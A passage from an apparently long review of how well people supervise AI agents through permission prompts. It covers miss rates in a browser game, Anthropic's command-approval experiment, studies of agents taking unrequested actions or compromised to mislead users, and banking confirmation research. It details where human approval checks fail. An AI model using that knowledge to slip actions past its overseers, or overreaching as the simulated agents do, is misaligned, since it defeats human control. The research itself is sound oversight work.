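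The type of threat mattered a great deal.

| Type of command | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive, such as deleting the whole disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system, such as a new scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored passwords for cloud services | 35.0% |

Destructive commands look alarming, and many developers have heard stories about them. A command that displays a password file can look harmless because it differs from one that displays a shopping list only in which file it opens. Players would produce this pattern if they recognized danger mainly by its best-known forms.

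The first row gives the most informative comparison with Anthropic's experiment. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, while the testers missed 86.4% of commands that Anthropic called clearly dangerous. Anthropic has not published its commands, so it is uncertain whether the two sets are similar. If they are, the studies differ even more on these commands than in their overall averages, and the results would also mean that many people can recognize such commands when they are looking for them.

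### Familiar names and disputed threats

Players did worst with commands that run one of the project's own scripts, such as the altered test script described earlier. In 9,482 decisions on three harmful commands of this kind, players missed the threat 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other attacks that sent data out or ran untrusted code. They approved one of the three 64.7% of the time, the highest miss rate among the game's 37 threats.

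The game showed the script's contents in the agent's log just above the prompt, so players had the information they needed. The game's author concludes that players may not have read the log closely. That is likely, since they had about six seconds per decision, though some may have read the contents without understanding them. The game also included similar routine commands, such as `npm test`, so players may have learned to approve any command that began the same way.

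There are only three such commands, so the contrast can't separate the effect of a familiar name from the effects of their other features. It does suggest that supplying a fact is not enough if the approver has to look outside the prompt to find it. Developers at work have more time than players, but they often have to open another file to see what a script does.

Players also refused safe commands. They refused 45% of requests to clear out a folder of build output, which a developer can regenerate in minutes. They refused 43% of requests to stop a program that was occupying a network port, and 59% of requests to fetch software packages from a company's internal server. The author picked out these commands because players often blocked them, so these figures don't give the overall false refusal rate. He does not publish that rate, so nobody can calculate an average $d'$ for the players.

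Some of the recorded mistakes were on requests about which developers could reasonably disagree. The game counted the agent's request to read the user's command-line settings file as a threat, and players approved it 45.9% of the time. Many developers keep passwords for online services in that file, but many others keep nothing secret there, and for them approval was correct. The request involving the internal package server raises a similar problem, since it is routine at a company that has such a server and suspicious anywhere else. Players can't tell which situation applies because the project is imaginary. scalex.dev accepts this criticism and takes it as evidence against asking developers to judge commands without context.

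### Sixty seconds of fatigue

The author also looked for fatigue. He grouped plays by the number of commands completed and left out players who had blocked everything. In every group, players improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end.

The article that introduced the game, scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, now describes this as fatigue that sets in within a minute. Time pressure fits the pattern better, because misses rose near the end of each play, when players would hurry to score a few last points, however many commands they had completed. If repetition were the cause, misses should start to rise after about the same number of commands in every group. The article also mentions the possibility of time pressure. The comparison between groups has the same weakness as Anthropic's, because the players who answered more commands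 were different people from those who answered fewer, or at least were playing differently.

The game's data have other limits. The figures count plays rather than people, and someone who plays five times can learn which commands are threats. Repeated plays could therefore change the average, probably by making people look better than they are on a first attempt. The author started collecting statistics only after the game had attracted some interest on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. A few people also submitted invented scores, including one that claimed 465 commands in 60 seconds, but a handful of false entries would hardly change an average over 40,000 plays.

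### Why one study found 86% and the other 34%

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Anthropic's experiment | Browser game |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about dangerous commands | None | Yes |
| Share of harmful requests | One prompt per session | About 34% |
| Other work | A coding task | None |
| Length | Over 50 prompts in some sessions | About ten prompts in 60 seconds |
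| Cost of a mistake | None | Lost points and a short freeze |
| Participants | Paid testers | Volunteers |
| Miss rate | 86.4% | 33.7% |

The warning probably matters most, because players opened the game to find dangerous commands, whereas the testers came to write software and had no particular reason to expect one. Developers at work are somewhere in between. They know an agent can do damage but rarely expect it from the next prompt.

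Prevalence alone could explain a gap of this size, at least in the previous section's model. The testers also had a second task, which makes people worse at monitoring automation. Players only had to judge commands, and they learned of their mistakes immediately through the penalty. This feedback and the frequent threats made the game similar to a training exercise.

Time pressure should have made players miss more threats. They missed far fewer, even with only seconds for each decision, so the other differences must have outweighed the time pressure. Players' knowledge may also explain part of the gap, since people who choose to play a game about command-line security probably know more about it than the average hired tester.

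No experiment has isolated any of these differences. An experiment that did would use the same commands and the same kind of participant, and change one condition at a time. For example, researchers could warn only half of a group of developers that an agent might propose something harmful. If the warned developers refused most of the dangerous commands, that would suggest the testers missed them because they didn't expect danger, and longer training in reading commands would do little to prevent such misses.

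Other direct evidence on coding agents is scarce. In October 2026 Salerno and colleagues wrote that no earlier study had examined how developers understand and decide on individual requests from a coding agent as they come up during development. Anthropic had by then counted such decisions in an artificial setting, but it did not report in its announcement what the testers understood. Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners about their decisions but did not count errors.

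Another experiment, which did not involve coding, suggests that people do not become good at catching harmful requests just because such requests are common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged requests from agents that handled email, documents and purchases. Half of the requests were unsafe. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and refused 8.3% of the legitimate ones. This group missed a larger share of unsafe requests than the game's players did, even though it took well over twice as long per decision (a median of 16 seconds) and unsafe requests were more common than in the game.

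The likely reason is that the short description left out information the reviewers needed. Two-thirds of the unsafe requests broke the user's instructions only in combination with earlier steps. For example, an agent asked to send an approved recipient a file that it had built from data the user wanted kept private. Even a suspicious reviewer with plenty of time could read such a prompt in full and find nothing wrong with it.

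## Experiments with email, travel and office agents

Outside programming, researchers have tested people supervising agents that sort email, book travel, screen job applicants and shop online. Error rates ranged from about 15% to more than 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted as an error. One experiment counted approvals of actions nobody had asked for, while others counted participants who didn't mention in a questionnaire that something looked odd.

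### Approving what nobody asked for

Yan ran the most direct test of everyday permission prompts in August 2026. The 113 participants, all from the United States, each supervised the simulated day described earlier, with 11 required actions and seven that were overreach. Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- 34 people allowed or denied every action;
- 44 people had an automated reviewer, which let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the participant;
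- 35 people set standing rules before the day began and answered whatever prompts those rules produced.

Every group saw the same descriptions of the actions. The table gives the share of overreach prompts that participants approved.

| Overreach action | Prompt for every action | Automated reviewer | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
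| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All overreach prompts | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

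The airport call, which costs nothing and which many people would welcome, raises all three averages. Without it, they are 32.4%, 39.8% and 60.7%.

Yan's participants who answered every prompt refused about 60% of the overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants had an easier job because they could understand the descriptions without technical knowledge, had nothing else to do, and knew that their task was to make decisions as the assistant acted.

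Yan also reports how often the required actions ran, which allows an estimate of how well participants told the two kinds of action apart. In the group that answered every prompt, 94.1% of required actions ran, so the false refusal rate was 5.9%. The miss rate was 40.3%. In the signal detection model from the section on attention, these two rates imply a $d'$ of about 1.8, close to the 2 assumed in that section's examples. For the conventional prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, $d'$ is about 1.3, which fits the explanation that its short descriptions left out information reviewers needed. Both estimates are rough because they pool people with different habits.

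The same model indicates how participants weighed the two errors. A false refusal rate of 5.9% puts their cutoff $c$ at about 1.56. With seven overreach actions for every 11 required ones, the odds that an action exactly at the cutoff was overreach were

$$\frac{7}{11}\,e^{d'c-d'^2/2}\approx 2.1.$$

Participants behaved as if they refused only when an action was about twice as likely to be overreach as not. That would be the right policy for someone who thought blocking a required action was twice as bad as allowing an unrequested one. The policy is defensible for a lounge pass, but harder to defend for permanently deleting a work record, which 12 of the 34 people in this group approved.

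### When software has already flagged the action

The automated reviewer in Yan's study passed all seven overreach actions and three required ones to participants. Participants knew that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, so each prompt was itself a mild warning. Overreach also made up seven of the ten prompts they saw, compared with seven of 18 in the group that answered everything.

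Both facts should have made these participants more suspicious, if they responded like people in experiments on rare targets. They still approved 46.1% of the overreach. The six-point difference from the other group could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the filter made people more careful.

If the software had blocked all ten of the actions it flagged, no overreach would have run, but three of the day's 11 required actions would have failed. The completion figures imply that participants approved about 89% of those three, which let the day's tasks continue. They also approved nearly half of the overreach that the software had flagged.

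The reviewer's perfect record on overreach is weak evidence about automated reviewers in general, because Yan had a model judge each of the 18 scripted actions once, before the study, and used the same decisions for every participant. The evidence that the reviewer saved effort is stronger, since participants who had it answered ten prompts instead of 18 and spent an average of 120 seconds on decisions instead of 142.

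### Why people with their own rules approved more

The 35 people who wrote rules had to decide how the agent should handle four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each, they could let the agent act automatically, have it ask first, or forbid the action. No option was selected in advance.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen people chose "ask" all four times. Their earlier answers help explain this. Before the day began, Yan had shown everyone two examples from each category, such as a small fee needed for a task and an optional extra nobody had requested. Participants gave different answers to the two examples 66 times, and in 53 of those cases they later chose "ask" as the rule. An "ask" rule makes sense for someone who wants some purchases and not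 others. But when participants had answered "never" to both examples or "allow" to both, they chose the matching rule only half the time (11 of 22).

Both actions that touched private information that day were overreach, so "never" would have been the better choice for that category. Ten people chose it and 23 chose "ask". They could not have known in advance what the agent would do, and in real life a ban on reading private messages would sometimes block useful work.

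People with rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40.3% among people who answered every prompt. This difference does not isolate the effect of writing rules, because participants' own choices determined which prompts they saw. The ten people who banned access to private information never received the prompt about private messages, and they were probably among the most likely to refuse it. Equally wary people in the group without rules did receive it, and their refusals lowered that group's approval rate.

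Of the 23 people with rules who saw the prompt about private messages, 17 (73.9%) approved it. The agent also read the messages automatically for the two people who had allowed it, and for none of the ten who had banned it. It therefore read the messages for 19 of the 35 people with rules (54%), compared with 35% of the group that answered every prompt.

A fairer comparison counts every overreach action in each group, including those that a rule settled without a prompt. For people with rules, the agent carried out 148 of 245 overreach actions, or 60.4%. Participants approved 133 of these at a prompt, and "allow" rules let 15 through. So the selection of prompts explains some of the 66.8%, but the agent still carried out a larger share of overreach actions for people with rules than for people without them, by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The share was also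 about 14 points higher than for people with the automated reviewer, although that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Even this comparison is not fully randomized. Yan assigned people to the three groups at random, but later recruited more people for the rules group alone because it was small. Only 16 of its 35 members came from the original sample. The later recruits do not explain the result, because among the original 94 participants, people with rules still blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who answered every prompt. However, those 94 were split into groups of 34, 44 and 16, which equal chances of assignment would rarely produce. More people may have abandoned the session when they had to write rules, in which case those who finished were no longer a random sample.

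Yan's data cannot show why rules led to more approvals. People who had chosen "ask" may have felt they had already taken care of safety, and treated each prompt as confirmation that the agent was obeying them. Or the rules group may have contained more easygoing people. The rules also did not reliably save time. They reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the total time, including writing the rules, was 129 seconds, compared with 142 for answering every prompt.

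### Mistakes or preferences

Yan's prompts described each action accurately, so users who approved an action consented to the agent going beyond its instructions. This failure is different from the agent tricking users or catching them off guard.

Participants' answers to questions before the day began offer a partial check on whether they wanted what they approved. In 56 cases, participants with rules faced a prompt for a type of overreach that they had said the agent should never carry out. They approved 24 of these prompts, and 17 of the 35 participants did so at least once. Those people either changed their minds within minutes or approved something they did not want. Changing one's mind would be reasonable when a vague idea about "an optional add-on" becomes a specific $12 insurance policy. It is harder to explain when the prompt says "Read your private messages" and the participant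 has just ruled that out.

Yan ended each session by asking participants whether they were fine with every action that had run. Their answers would separate mistakes from preferences better than the approvals do. Participants also rated their sense of control. The ratings were high in all three groups and did not differ reliably, even though the agent took noticeably more unrequested actions for the group with rules.

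Participants in the simulated day lost no real money on the lounge pass and exposed no real messages. People might refuse more often when the bank account is their own, or approve more often after a month in which the agent has done nothing wrong.

### Noticing that an agent's work is wrong

People can also fail to notice that an agent has gone wrong when there is no prompt to answer. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are You Sure?* using HAT-Lab, a research platform where people work with simulated agents. Its nine tasks include choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report, answering email and comparing ride prices. In every task, the researchers had compromised the agent so that it misled the user or acted against their interests.

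The 303 participants each completed three tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. The tutorial encouraged them to concentrate on the work so that they would not be on guard. Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. The mildest was a single notice at the start, and the second was a small reminder beside every agent response. The strongest was an alert that appeared when the agent produced suspicious output and stopped the work until the participant acknowledged it.

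After each task, a questionnaire asked whether the participant had noticed anything unusual. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. By that measure, participants noticed 8.6% of the attacks with the single notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. Fewer could describe what had gone wrong. The rate of correct identification was 17.2% with the alert and 2.7% in what appears to be the single-notice group.

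The experiment measured whether people became suspicious on their own, which is harder than answering a direct question about a specific action. Participants did not have to allow or deny anything, so these percentages are not comparable with a refusal rate at a permission prompt. Someone could throw away a poor cover letter without calling it unusual, or notice an odd medical score and use the report anyway. Some attacks also left less for the user to see than a prompt would show.

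Every task contained an attack, so the experiment could not measure how often people would have reported something unusual about an honest agent. This matters most for the alert, because interrupting people to warn them of suspicious output may lead more of them to answer "unsure", whether or not they have seen anything wrong. The rise in correct identification suggests that the alert did more than increase "unsure" answers, unless it revealed the answer.

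Even with an alert designed to appear at the right moment, participants reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of the tasks. The alert raised the rate of noticing from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, but only from 7.9% to 15% for ride prices and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues suggest that people can check a letter at a glance, whereas checking a travel plan or an email takes work. This fits Herley's argument that people skip a check when it takes too much effort. However, only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15% is three people.

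### How many people saw each warning

Li and colleagues give two different sets of group sizes. Their description of the method lists 101 people with the single notice, 103 with the reminder and 99 with the alert, but their results tables list 183, 60 and 60.

The percentages match the results tables if each task is counted separately. With three tasks per person, the noticing rates correspond to 47 of 549 tasks in one group, 36 of 180 in another and 45 of 180 in the third. The published overall average of 14.1% also fits these group sizes, whereas three nearly equal groups would have given an average of about 18%.

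The 8.6% is therefore a share of tasks, although the paper presents it as a share of participants. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed something in at least one of their three tasks.

The group sizes also cast doubt on the comparison between warnings. The paper reports random assignment and balanced groups, but a fair three-way draw would almost never put 183 of 303 people in one group. The researchers may have tested the warnings at different times or recruited people for them differently, in which case some of the difference in noticing could come from the people rather than the warnings. If the groups were comparable, the gap between the single notice and the two stronger warnings is too large to be chance. The gap between the reminder and the alert could be chance, so the data do not show that an alert that interrupts people works better than a constant reminder.

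### Were experts really worse?

Li and colleagues claim that technical experts noticed fewer attacks than other people. They attribute this to experts judging the quality of what an agent produces and forgetting to question how it was working. In all three groups, professionals with advanced technical or coding experience did notice attacks at slightly lower rates.

| Warning | Technical professionals | Other participants |
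|---|---|---|
| Single notice | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Constant reminder | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Li and colleagues report no statistical test of these differences. The percentages and group sizes imply that professionals noticed attacks in 44 of 357 tasks and the others in 84 of 552. After allowing for the different warnings, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six. That estimate is too low because it treats every task as independent, when each person did three.

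The professionals also did different tasks, because the researchers gave the two coding tasks and the medical report to people with relevant backgrounds. If attacks in those tasks were harder to spot, professionals would have scored lower for that reason alone. A separate test found that people with postgraduate degrees noticed fewer attacks than people with less education (4.6% of tasks against 10.7%, p = 0.0028), but a postgraduate degree is not the same as technical expertise, so this result does not support the claim. The evidence better fits the more modest conclusion that technical expertise gave people no visible protection.

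Trust during the task was much more strongly associated with noticing attacks. Participants who put little trust in the agent's output noticed 23.2% of attacks, against 7.0% for those who trusted it more. But participants rated their trust after finishing the task, so low trust may be a result of noticing an attack as well as a cause.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Websites can mislead an agent and its supervisor at the same time. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied website designs that steer people towards choices they would not otherwise make, such as boxes ticked in advance. They built 16 shopping, social media and video websites, each with one such design, and first tested six agents without supervision. Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, was the most cautious. It avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask for confirmation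 in the other five. Three general-purpose models with browser tools each fell for six. These systems date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may perform differently.

In the second part, 22 people did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised Operator on the other eight. In this simulated supervision, participants watched a recording of Operator at work and could pause it. Letting the recording continue counted as approval, and skipping the rest counted as disagreement.

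People avoided 72% of the manipulations on average when working alone and about 85% when supervising. The paper's text reports improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its results table shows improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. About ten to 12 people did each task in each condition, so one person's decision changes a task's result by eight to ten percentage points.

The average doesn't show where the supervisors' judgement made a difference, so the next table separates the five designs for which Operator had stopped to ask when it worked alone.

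| Manipulative design | Operator alone | Avoided by person alone | Avoided by person supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | Stopped to ask | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded questions | Stopped to ask | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure of information | Stopped to ask | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Unnecessary registration | Stopped to ask | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Disguised information | Stopped to ask | 20.0% | 33.3% |
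| Average of the other 11 designs | Avoided all | 89.9% | 98.4% |

For the other 11 designs, a supervisor could usually succeed by letting the recording run, since Operator avoided the manipulation itself. Much of the high overall score for supervision is therefore due to the agent. The five designs for which Operator had stopped are a better test of supervisors, who avoided an average of 54% of them, up from 33% when people worked alone. That is a real improvement if it holds up in a larger sample, but supervisors still let nearly half of these manipulations through.

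Operator on its own fell for none of the 16, because stopping to ask meant it did not give in. It also left those five tasks unfinished. As in Yan's experiment, the software paused at most of the right places, but the person it consulted often approved the action despite the problem.

Tang and colleagues found that supervisors often succeeded without recognizing the manipulation, by stopping the recording when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Supervisors faced no penalty for stopping, and every website contained a manipulative design, so a person who stopped every recording would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore could not measure needless stops. Some of the improvement may reflect a greater willingness to stop recordings rather than a better ability to tell manipulative websites from others.

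Supervisors reported noticing something manipulative in 34% of tasks, compared with 41% when they worked alone. With 176 tasks in each condition, that difference could be chance, but the interviews also suggest that supervisors noticed less. Several people said they saw only the product Operator picked, not the alternatives. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why Operator made its choices, and eight described switching back and forth between its written plan and the web page.

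### Preventing a bad action or catching it

The results so far suggest that people do better when a problem never reaches them than when they have to stop it. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by having 48 participants supervise agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how much the person delegated and how closely they stayed involved.

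The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered a problematic action more reliably than it affected whether they corrected one they could see. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people did not get better at intervening by as much. In interviews, intervention depended both on having the right controls and on recognizing when the situation called for human judgement.

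This is a problem for approving whole plans. Deciding the agent's steps in advance may prevent many bad actions, but if one occurs anyway, the person who approved the plan seems no better prepared to stop it.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies finding that several systems in which people and agents work together performed better than fully autonomous ones. But better task performance does not show that the people caught harmful actions.

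### What counted as an error

The four main studies used the following definitions. For HAT-Lab, the rates are the shares of attacks that participants did not notice.

| Study | What people did | What counted as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | Allowed or denied accurately described actions | Approving an action outside the task, even if the person wanted it | 40.3% with every prompt, 46.1% with an automated reviewer, 66.8% with own rules |
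| Li and colleagues | Worked with a compromised agent, then answered questions | Reporting nothing unusual, whether or not the person used the output | 91.4% with a single notice, 80.0% with a reminder, 75.0% with an alert |
| Tang and colleagues | Used manipulative websites alone or watched a recorded agent use them | Letting the website's manipulation succeed | 28% alone, about 15% supervising |
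| Chen and colleagues | Supervised an agent on live websites | Failing to correct a problematic action once it was visible | Less affected by strategy than the number of problematic actions was |

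## Experiments with altered payment and login requests

The prompts in Yan's experiment and in the browser game accurately described actions that were dangerous or that nobody had asked for. In online banking, by contrast, criminals can alter a transfer after the customer enters it, so the bank asks the customer to confirm a transfer in which only the account number or amount is wrong. The request still comes from the real bank, looks the way it always does and arrives when the customer expects it. Researchers have tested people with such requests since at least 2007, but studies of agents rarely use them.

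Errors are also easier to count when a payment has been altered, because approving a payment to a stranger instead of the plumber is always a mistake, whereas a participant in Yan's simulated day might have wanted the lounge pass. The customer can also usually check the request against something, such as an invoice.

### What European law leaves to the payer

The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires banks and other providers to link an online payment to a specific amount and a specific payee, as slides from Bern University of Applied Sciences (2024) point out. The details are in Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which took effect in September 2019. It sets four main conditions:

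- the payer must learn the amount and the payee;
- the authentication code must be specific to that amount and payee;
- the bank may accept only a code that corresponds to them;
- any change to either one must invalidate the code.

Suppose a customer confirms a payment of €300 to a plumber. If someone then changes the amount to €3,000, the code the bank created for the payment no longer works. But if someone changes the amount before the bank creates the code, the bank treats the altered payment as the original and issues a valid code for it. The bank also shows the customer the altered details, as the law requires. After that, the only safeguard in Article 5 is the customer's own check of those details.

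Haupert and Gabert (2019), in *How to Attack PSD2 Internet Banking*, call the regulation a clear improvement but note that it does not address all the human weak points. Those weak points also affect who bears the loss from an unauthorized payment. Under the directive, the bank normally does, but a customer who has been grossly negligent can bear all of it. Missing a digit is hard to call negligent if many ordinary people would have missed it.

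Software that runs agents could apply the same rule to action-bound approvals, so that an approval lapses if any detail of the action changes. Users could then be sure that the command they saw is the one that runs, though they might still have misunderstood it.

### How much has to change before people notice

The best-known experiment is by AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*. Participants made a series of transfers as customers of a simulated bank. For each transfer, the bank texted them the destination account number and a code, and they copied the code into the website to confirm. In some messages the account number was not the one the participant had meant to pay.

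*Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs* (Alhanahnah and Chadwick, 2016) reports an experiment with 92 people. When the change was obvious, 21% of the altered transfers went through, compared with 61% when only one of the eight digits had changed.

Descriptions of the obvious change differ slightly. The university's press release, *Human error puts online banking security at risk* (2007), gives it as five or more digits. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (2010), which includes a later summary by three of the researchers, Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, describes it as half the digits. The summary also treats 21% of attacks and 21% of users as equivalent, which is correct only if each person faced the same number of attacks.

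A simple model shows how one group of people could produce both miss rates. Suppose 20% of customers never compare the numbers, and the rest compare four digits chosen at random. If a number has $n$ digits, of which $j$ have changed, someone who compares $k$ of them misses the change with probability

$$\binom{n-j}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Someone who compares four of the eight digits has a 50% chance of missing the change if one digit is altered, and about a 1.4% chance if four are. Including the people who never look raises the overall miss rates to 60% and 21%. The second column of the table gives the rates for the same habits with a 22-character German international account number.

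| Change | Eight-digit number | 22-character number |
|---|---|---|
| One character | 60% | 85% |
| Half the characters | 21% | 24% |

The share of people who never look and the number of digits compared are invented to fit the published results, so the close fit is not evidence for the model. The model also assumes that people compare a random selection of digits, whereas real customers probably look at the first or last few. Still, it suggests that the two miss rates have different causes. In the model, nearly everyone who misses the obvious change never looked, so a reminder to check might help them. Two-thirds of those who miss the slight change did look, and they need an easier way to compare.

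The 21% figure is more relevant to bank fraud because, as Alhanahnah and Chadwick point out, a criminal would need luck or ingenuity to obtain an account whose number differs by only one digit from the intended one. An agent's accidental mistakes, however, may well be small. It might choose the wrong J. Smith from an address book, or a folder whose name differs by one letter from the right one.

### Checking against the wrong thing

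In *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, Haupert and Gabert (2019) asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices. Each customer confirmed the payments with the method they already used at their own bank. The researchers altered the account number for the second transfer, and the confirmation page on the computer displayed the altered number.

Most participants did not verify their transfers. Many others compared the details on their confirmation device with the computer screen instead of the invoice. Both showed the same wrong account, so this check did not expose the attack. Participants with a technical background were less likely to fall for it.

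Haupert's dissertation on mobile banking security, *Sicherheit mobiler Bankgeschäfte zwischen Innovation und Regulierung* (2019), concludes that people often don't know which steps are essential, partly because banks give them misleading information. When Haupert and Gabert tried one German savings bank's website in April 2019, the confirmation page showed the full transfer details to customers who used text messages or an app, but none to customers who used a card reader. Someone who learned what to check with one method could easily check the wrong thing with another.

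A similar error is easy to make with an agent. Suppose an agent reads an invoice, writes "I'll pay Northside Plumbing $420" in the chat and then asks for approval of a $420 payment to Northside Plumbing. The chat and the prompt agree, but both depend on the agent's reading of the invoice. If the invoice was for $240, the user will find out only by opening it. *(An invented example.)*

Researchers at TU Berlin (2017) also found that most people did not check. In a test where the details of a transfer changed in the background, 65% of participants did not compare the account number on their phone or code generator with the one they were supposed to enter, and 70% did not check the amount. People who do compare can still overlook a change, so the miss rates are, if anything, higher than these figures.

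A summary from the same project, TU Berlin's *Zusammenfassung der Ergebnisse* (2017), gives a more favourable figure of 28% for participants who used a code without checking the amount or the account number. This can't describe the same people doing the same task, because if 65% skip one check and 70% skip the other, at least 35% must skip both. The 28% probably comes from a different part of the project, which would mean that how much people checked varied with the task even within one research programme.

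In another scenario from the Berlin project, participants received a fraudulent request to send money back. Although 44% did not recognize the fraud, only 12% sent the money. If the HAT-Lab participants, who worked with compromised agents, behaved similarly, far fewer would act on an agent's bad output than would fail to notice anything wrong.

### Spoken details and paid online workers

Alhanahnah and Chadwick tested whether hearing the details of a transfer helps people notice a change. Ten master's students copied five transfers from a printed sheet and confirmed them on a simulated device that displayed the account number and amount. They then repeated the task with a device that also read the details aloud. One account number in each set had one wrong digit. Seven of the ten missed it with the display alone, and four missed it with speech. Everyone used the speaking device second, so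 practice could explain some of the improvement. With only ten people, the difference could also easily be due to chance.

A larger version used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks. Each worker used only one of the devices, and the number of altered digits ranged from one to the whole account number. Of the workers using the display, 12% noticed the change, compared with 33% of those using speech. Speech did better at every size of change except one digit, the only size at which it had seemed to help the students.

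The 88% miss rate with the display is close to the 86% in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. The tasks were quite different, but in both experiments the participants were paid and risked nothing of their own. Alhanahnah and Chadwick suspect that many workers accepted everything to finish quickly. They had already discarded more than four-fifths of the 2,249 submissions, mostly because the worker had not entered all five transfers correctly or had refused them all.

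The analysis included only workers who had refused at most one transfer, which excluded anyone who refused both the altered transfer and a correct one. The results therefore can't show whether the speaking device also led people to refuse more correct transfers.

### Catching a change while typing

People did much better when the change happened in front of them. In *IntegriScreen* (2020), participants filled in ten transfer forms while the computer occasionally altered something they had entered. They caught 51 of 56 changes, a miss rate of 9%, although nobody had told them what to look for.

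Someone filling in a form is already looking at it and has just read the correct value, while a customer at the confirmation stage thinks the work is finished. The *IntegriScreen* software also helped somewhat by marking certain changes on the screen. The test was preliminary and the changes were frequent, so the 9% figure is probably too optimistic for ordinary banking.

Other designs take the comparison away from the customer. Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang proposed that the customer photograph the transfer on the computer screen and the phone compare it with the bank's text message. Twelve people tried the photograph step a total of 60 times, and the phone read the details correctly 49 times. Phone cameras have improved since 2010, but the phone will still report a match if the computer shows the altered account number, as it did in Haupert and Gabert's experiment.

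Many German banks adopted a card reader into which the customer types the transfer details a second time. The reader calculates a code from these details. If the bank has received different details, the code does not work and the payment fails. Alhanahnah and Chadwick prefer this device to their own because mistakes stop a payment instead of letting it through. It still relies on the customer to copy from the invoice and not from the screen, and a typing error blocks a legitimate payment. Customers may also dislike it, since participants in the Berlin project found text-message codes easier to use than a later kind of card reader that receives the details from the computer screen.

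For a large payment, an agent's permission prompt could similarly ask the user to type the amount they expect to pay. Typing the amount may be reasonable for one prompt a day, but it would be too much work for 50.

### How current the evidence is

These experiments date from 2007 to 2020, and several tested codes sent by text message. Banks have since moved many customers to phone apps. Haupert warned in 2019 that this lets people start and confirm a payment on the same device, without the separate display that the older methods provided. *Usable Confirmation Method in Online Banking Transactions* (Kiakolaie, 2024) evaluated a new way to help customers detect manipulated screens, but did not repeat the earlier tests.

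Banks must know more than outsiders about how customers confirm payments, but *Towards a Virtual Bank for Evaluating Security Aspects* (Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen, 2016) describes banks' own testing as closed and proprietary. The published miss rates are good evidence that many people fail to check, but they don't reliably estimate how many would fail today with a particular bank's app.

### Login requests nobody started

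Many companies protect accounts by sending a notification to the owner's phone when someone tries to sign in, asking them to approve or refuse. If the owner has not tried to sign in, the request is wrong whatever it displays, and the owner does not have to compare a long number.

Microsoft stated in 2022 that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. It gave the figure in a blog post without describing the studies behind it. The rate is far below any of the miss rates for altered payments, probably because the notification arrives when the person is doing something else and has no reason to expect it. It is still high enough to matter to a large organization. If 500 employees each received one such request and each had an independent 1% chance of approving it, the probability of at least one approval would be

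$$1-0.99^{500}\approx 99\%.$$

People are much worse at noticing altered requests when they expect a request. In *Exploring Phone-Based Authentication Vulnerabilities in Single Sign-On Systems*, Tolbert, Hess and colleagues tested participants who were already signing in when a manipulated request arrived. None of the 12 people who reached this part of the experiment noticed anything wrong. With so few participants, the true share who would notice could be as high as a quarter. Participants' reports and the researchers' observations indicated that participants only glanced at the requests.

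An agent's permission prompt is usually closer to this second situation, because the user has started a task and expects the agent to ask for things. Microsoft's 1% would therefore be a misleading estimate of how often people approve bad requests from agents.

Number matching is a common remedy for unrequested logins. The sign-in screen displays a number, and the person must enter or select the same number on their phone. Someone who has not started a login has no number to match. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for notifications from its authenticator app in 2023. Tolbert and colleagues concluded from their analysis of the mechanism that matching fixes one of the two weaknesses they studied but not the other. They did not measure how much it reduces mistaken approvals.

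Number matching could help a user who runs several agents at once, since it would prevent them from approving one agent's request while thinking of another's. But the number only identifies the session a request belongs to, so a user can match it correctly and still approve a command that deletes the wrong folder.

### When approvers can't read the request

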